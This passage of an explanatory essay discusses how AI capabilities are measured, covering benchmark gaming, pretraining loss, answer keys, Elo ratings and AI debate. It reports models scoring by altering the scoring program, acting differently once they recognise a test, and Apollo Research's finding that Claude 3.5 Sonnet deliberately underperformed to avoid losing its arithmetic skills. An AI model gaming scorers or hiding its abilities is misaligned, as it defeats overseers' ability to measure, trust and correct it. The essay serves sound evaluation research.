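Developers know which benchmarks the public watches, and some train their models with those benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leading models than they are. Epoch AI runs many tests itself so it doesn't have to rely on the results developers choose to publish.

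Models also sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the program that scores it. METR searches its results for signs of this, and people review the suspicious cases before it publishes a horizon.

A model that recognises a test is a harder problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that as models improve, they become better at spotting invented data and obstacles that seem too convenient, so a test that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. In a recent OpenAI study, the models that thought most about what a tester wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. The tests still had some value, because models that did better on them also tended to do better in real use.

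That study concerned behaviour, but a model could also hide its abilities. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. When the model read in a document that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored too well, its accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. A legal limit on capability would create a similar situation for every model near the limit.

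Pretraining loss is less open to this problem because the tester reads the model's probabilities directly, usually before later training has given the model any goals it could advance by scoring badly. Since loss and tests of competence have different weaknesses, a large disagreement between them would be a reason to investigate. If a new model had much lower loss than its predecessor but no better test results, the testers might have failed to draw out its abilities, or the model might be hiding them.

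### When the examiners know less than the machine

To show superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, a test must allow scores well above those of the best people. An exam with an answer key doesn't, because a machine can do no better than agree with the people who wrote the key. If 5 per cent of their answers are wrong, a machine that makes no mistakes will score 95 per cent, the same as a machine that gets 5 per cent of the questions wrong on an exam with a perfect key.

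This problem is worse in tests of judgement. If examiners treat expert opinion as the right answer, they will mark a machine down whenever its judgement is better than the experts'. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks probably reflect poor judgement, because current models are also weak at other work of this kind. But the same results from a much more capable machine could mean that its judgement was either poor or better than the experts'.

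One solution is to test systems on problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a given number, even if finding them took a supercomputer. The AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP are a more impressive example. Lean can check each step even if no mathematician understands the idea behind the proof, though people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it does. No person had proved the result in more than forty years, so the proofs are evidence of ability beyond what the best human minds had achieved on that problem.

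Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing a model by training it only on what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would show that a machine could match one of the greatest human achievements, but people could recognise that success only because they already know the theory.

Competition doesn't need an answer key at all. A chess referee who plays badly can still tell who has won. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, a player who is d points ahead of an opponent can expect to score

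1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent, and there is no highest rating. Someone could use such a scale to define "much smarter" as, say, a 99 per cent score against the best person in a field. The choice of 99 would be arbitrary, but at least people could agree on whether a machine had reached it. Business, law and military planning are partly competitive too, though a contest in any of them takes much longer than a game of chess and luck plays a larger part.

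Forecasting and experimental science allow a similar test, in which answers are checked against events or experiments. A machine could publish a thousand predictions, or designs for materials that no one has made, and people could compare its record with that of the best experts. In medicine or economics, the results may take years.

Researchers have tried having two AI systems argue opposite sides of questions that no one can check directly, with a human as judge. They hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who had no help. These judges could have understood all the evidence by reading the story. It is an open question whether debate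 works when judges could not understand the evidence even with unlimited time.

Bostrom's definition also includes general wisdom and social skills, which are the hardest to test in any of these ways. If a machine advises a government to take an unpopular course and the country prospers over the next twenty years, nobody can rerun those years with different advice to see whether the advice made the difference. Asking people to rate the advice when they receive it doesn't help much either, because a machine that was very persuasive but not wise could win them over as easily as a wise one.
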